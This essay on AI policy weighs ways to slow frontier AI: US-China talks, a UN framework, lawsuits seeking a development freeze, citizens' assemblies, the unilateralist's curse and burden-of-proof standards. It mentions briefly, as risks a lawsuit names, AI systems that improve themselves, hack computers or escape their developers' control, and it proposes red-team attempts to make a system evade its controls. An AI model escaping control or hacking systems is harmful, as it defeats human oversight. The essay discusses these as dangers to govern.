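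After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's account said AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*), but neither phrase requires any training run to stop.

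The case for expecting more from these talks rests on Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. Hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them keep their posts, but any one can leave to catch a hare. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, compares a shared slowdown to the stag and a temporary lead to the hare. On this view, both sides would rather slow down together than race, and they race only because they don't trust each other.

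Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two rival countries, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that its rival will too. Inspectors could provide that confidence without a world government to force either country to slow down.

But if racing while the rival stands still is worth 12, a report that the rival has stopped is a reason to speed up, and inspections make matters worse. Landemore and Tang assume that a lead might ruin the leader along with everyone else. Trump's remark suggests that he values winning at closer to 12 than to 6. Better evidence of the danger might change that valuation, but inspectors can't.

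On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN includes the governments that a deal between the United States and China would leave out. But each member has one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has as much voting power as India. The assembly's resolutions on such matters aren't binding. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them. A framework could still set a standard that the two countries later enforce, and poorer governments could use the negotiations to ask for medicine or computing power in return for their support.

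### Asking a court to stop it

Courts can bind companies that governments have left alone. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

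- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is conduct that harms the health of many people or interferes with their use of property. The standard example is a factory that fills a neighbourhood with smoke.

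Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. It includes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Altman's statement in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. These statements make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But a chief executive's guess about the future of AI doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous, and a judge may want proof about the models the companies are building now.

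The plaintiffs first need *legal standing*, the right to bring the case. A 2004 California ballot measure requires private plaintiffs who use the unfair competition law to have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. According to Swenson, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with harms from AI, which may be enough. In 2023 California's supreme court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time countering a policy that threatened its mission. The US Supreme Court was stricter the next year, when it ruled that medical groups had no standing to challenge the FDA's rules on the abortion pill mifepristone, even though they had spent money opposing those rules. The nonprofits therefore have a better chance in a state court.

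A case about the survival of humanity may depend on the working hours of a few charities, because plaintiffs must show harm to themselves. Without that rule, anyone could use the courts to fight any policy they disliked. But it works better for harms that have already happened, and nobody could sue after an extinction. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are sceptical about suing to prevent such a disaster.

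A cancer patient who would lose from a freeze isn't a party to the case either. The companies will probably raise the patient's interests because that helps them, but they can settle without asking any patients.

States can usually sue to protect their residents even when they haven't lost money themselves. In October eight of them sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. According to Claims Journal, they also want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted that order would have to decide what counts as proof of alignment, which AI researchers haven't settled.

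Other plaintiffs, a group of AI users from two states, oppose a slowdown. They have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, arguing that the companies broke competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The users claim that the agreement may harm paying subscribers, Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports.

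Safety may be a poor defence for AI companies that agree to slow down together. In 1978 an American engineers' society told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that only Congress could make such an exception to competition law. Similar public statements don't prove that companies made a deal, and each company can still slow down on its own. But if they want to set the pace together, they probably need a law that lets them. This requirement is right, because without it a few competitors could limit everyone's access to AI by calling the limit a safety measure.

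### Voters and citizens' assemblies

Swiss voters have twice decided whether to pause a technology. In 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, about 55% of them approved a ten-year ban on new nuclear power plants, but on the same day they refused to shut the existing ones. In 2003, 58% rejected campaigners' proposal to extend the ban. In 2017, after a nuclear accident in Japan, voters approved a law banning new plants indefinitely.

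The other pause began in 2005, when voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. Parliament has repeatedly extended it, and it was still in force twenty years later. The nuclear pause ended when renewing it required another popular vote, but Parliament could renew the crop pause itself. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they suggest that who has to renew a pause may matter as much as its original length.

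A referendum lets many people decide but gives each of them little reason to study the question. A *citizens' assembly* instead gives a small group a reason to study it, and time to hear experts and argue. Organisers choose the members at random and adjust the selection so that the group resembles the population. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang, notes that polls provide only broad indicators of what people think of AI regulation. An assembly can show what people think once they have heard the drawbacks.

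Taiwan used a citizens' assembly in 2024, when Audrey Tang was its digital minister, to deal with online scams that used AI to fake celebrities' faces and voices. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 of the people who volunteered. They met online in groups of about ten. They wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements and to be liable for victims' losses, and within months parliament passed a law with similar rules. The assembly worked quickly, but its question was easy because almost nobody wants scams. Whether to slow AI is a harder question, since some of the participants could die as a result of slowing it.

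The European Union held a citizens' panel on a larger subject, democratic resilience. The panel finished its third and last session in November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. About 150 citizens deliberated over three months and made 23 recommendations, as AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026) reports. They discussed technology but were not asked about the pace of frontier AI, and the Commission doesn't have to follow their advice.

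Landemore and Tang want a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, to set the pace of frontier AI. They argue that evaluators the companies bring in can't reassure a rival, and that everyone needs a witness they all find credible. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation, wants to make assemblies part of international AI governance.

A random sample of 150 people from around the world would include about 26 from China, six from the United States and a dozen from low-income countries. Such a sample would fit the all-affected principle much better than any parliament does. But on average only one of the 150 would be in the last year of life, and that person might be too ill to attend. Organisers would have to reserve places for seriously ill people and hold some sessions in hospitals.

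The assembly would also need someone to carry out its decision. Ireland solved this problem for abortion by combining a citizens' assembly with a referendum. The assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on the subject and recommended legalisation, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to change the constitution. There is no world electorate to do the same for AI, so a global assembly would rely on governments to carry out its decision, even though it was supposed to be independent of them.

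### Deciders who can afford to wait

According to Bostrom, a pause could last forever if the people in charge are always "neither very old nor very sick", because waiting would always suit them.

This doesn't describe the people who hold power now. The next table applies Bostrom's first timing model to three of them, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year.

| Decider | Age in December 2026 | Average years left at that age | Best wait for that person |
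| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donald Trump | 80 | 8 | None |
| A typical US senator | Mid-sixties | 19 | 4 years |
| Sam Altman | 41 | 38 | 9 years |

The waits would be longer with realistic death rates, but their order would be the same. If these people followed only their own medical interests, politicians would be more impatient than company leaders. Trump does oppose a slowdown and Altman has called for one, but Trump's stated reason is China, and it would be unfair to assume he is thinking of his own health.

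Bostrom's fear applies much better to an international agency. UN staff must normally retire at 65, and people who become seriously ill usually stop work sooner. A UN body that decided when to lift a worldwide halt would be run by almost exactly the people he describes, and no competitor could overtake them. Every year, its officials could honestly judge that one more year of tests was reasonable. Giving seats and votes to older people and patients would help, as would requiring the agency to publish how many people it expects to die during each extension.

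Too many dying members would cause the opposite problem, because someone with a year to live may accept a gamble that would be terrible for a child. The aim is a group whose ages and health resemble those of the people it decides for.

### One launch binds everyone

A small group acting in its own interest can decide either to wait or to go ahead. A launch needs only one willing developer. When several parties can each take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it is taken. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016.

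Suppose five companies could launch superintelligence, a launch would in fact be disastrous, and each company has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one launches is

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%.

If a launch needed three of the five companies to agree, the chance of disaster would fall to just under 1%. So companies can be dangerous as a group even if each is careful and none is greedy.

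The same calculation is also an argument against vetoes. If a launch would be safe and each of five governments independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one would veto it. Patients who needed it would then die waiting. A majority rule reduces the risk of both approving a dangerous launch and blocking a safe one. It helps less if the governments rely on the same tests or experts, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

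### Who should have to prove their case

Choosing who bears the burden of proof can settle the dispute over slowing AI, because the side that bears it usually loses when the evidence is unclear. If people who want a slowdown must prove that it would make everyone safer, companies will carry on, because nobody can prove that yet. If developers must prove that superintelligence is safe, they will have to stop for the same reason.

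How sure a government needs to be that a delay would reduce the risk of extinction depends on how many lives the delay could save and how many would be lost to it. A year's delay might achieve nothing, but if it cut the risk by one percentage point, it would save 82 million lives on average. If the range in the lung cancer cases applied to every cause of death, a year's delay would lead to between about 620,000 and 28 million deaths.

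| Deaths from a year's delay | Chance of success that would justify it |
| --- | --- |
| 620,000 | 0.8% |
| 28 million | 34% |
| 62 million (every death in the year) | 76% |

If all deaths count equally, a government should sometimes order a delay that will probably achieve nothing. The civil court standard, that a claim is more likely true than not, would be too strict for a slowdown in the first two rows of the table and too lenient in the last. Someone who thinks superintelligence would soon prevent nearly all deaths can reasonably demand strong evidence before any delay, while someone who expects only better cancer drugs should demand very little evidence.

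The table doesn't do much to help developers justify a launch that endangers everyone, because it only shows what would justify a delay. Developers are creating the danger and hold the test results that outsiders would need to assess it, so they should have to show that a particular system's risk is below a limit that somebody else has set. Requiring them to show that there is no risk would amount to a permanent ban.

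People who propose a slowdown should also bear a burden of proof, but for different claims. They should say which safety work the extra time is for, estimate how many patients will die because of the delay, and explain how they will help those patients. A longer pause should also require stronger evidence. A ten-year halt lasts forty times as long as a three-month one and could cause at least forty times as many deaths, so evidence that justifies three months may be far too weak to justify ten years.

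If two years of safety research found nothing useful, one side could argue that more delay was pointless and the other that a launch was still too dangerous. A government should therefore say before a pause begins which findings would end it and which would extend it. For example, it could promise to let development resume if independent teams failed to make a system evade its controls in a thousand attempts, and to seek a new vote if any attempt succeeded.
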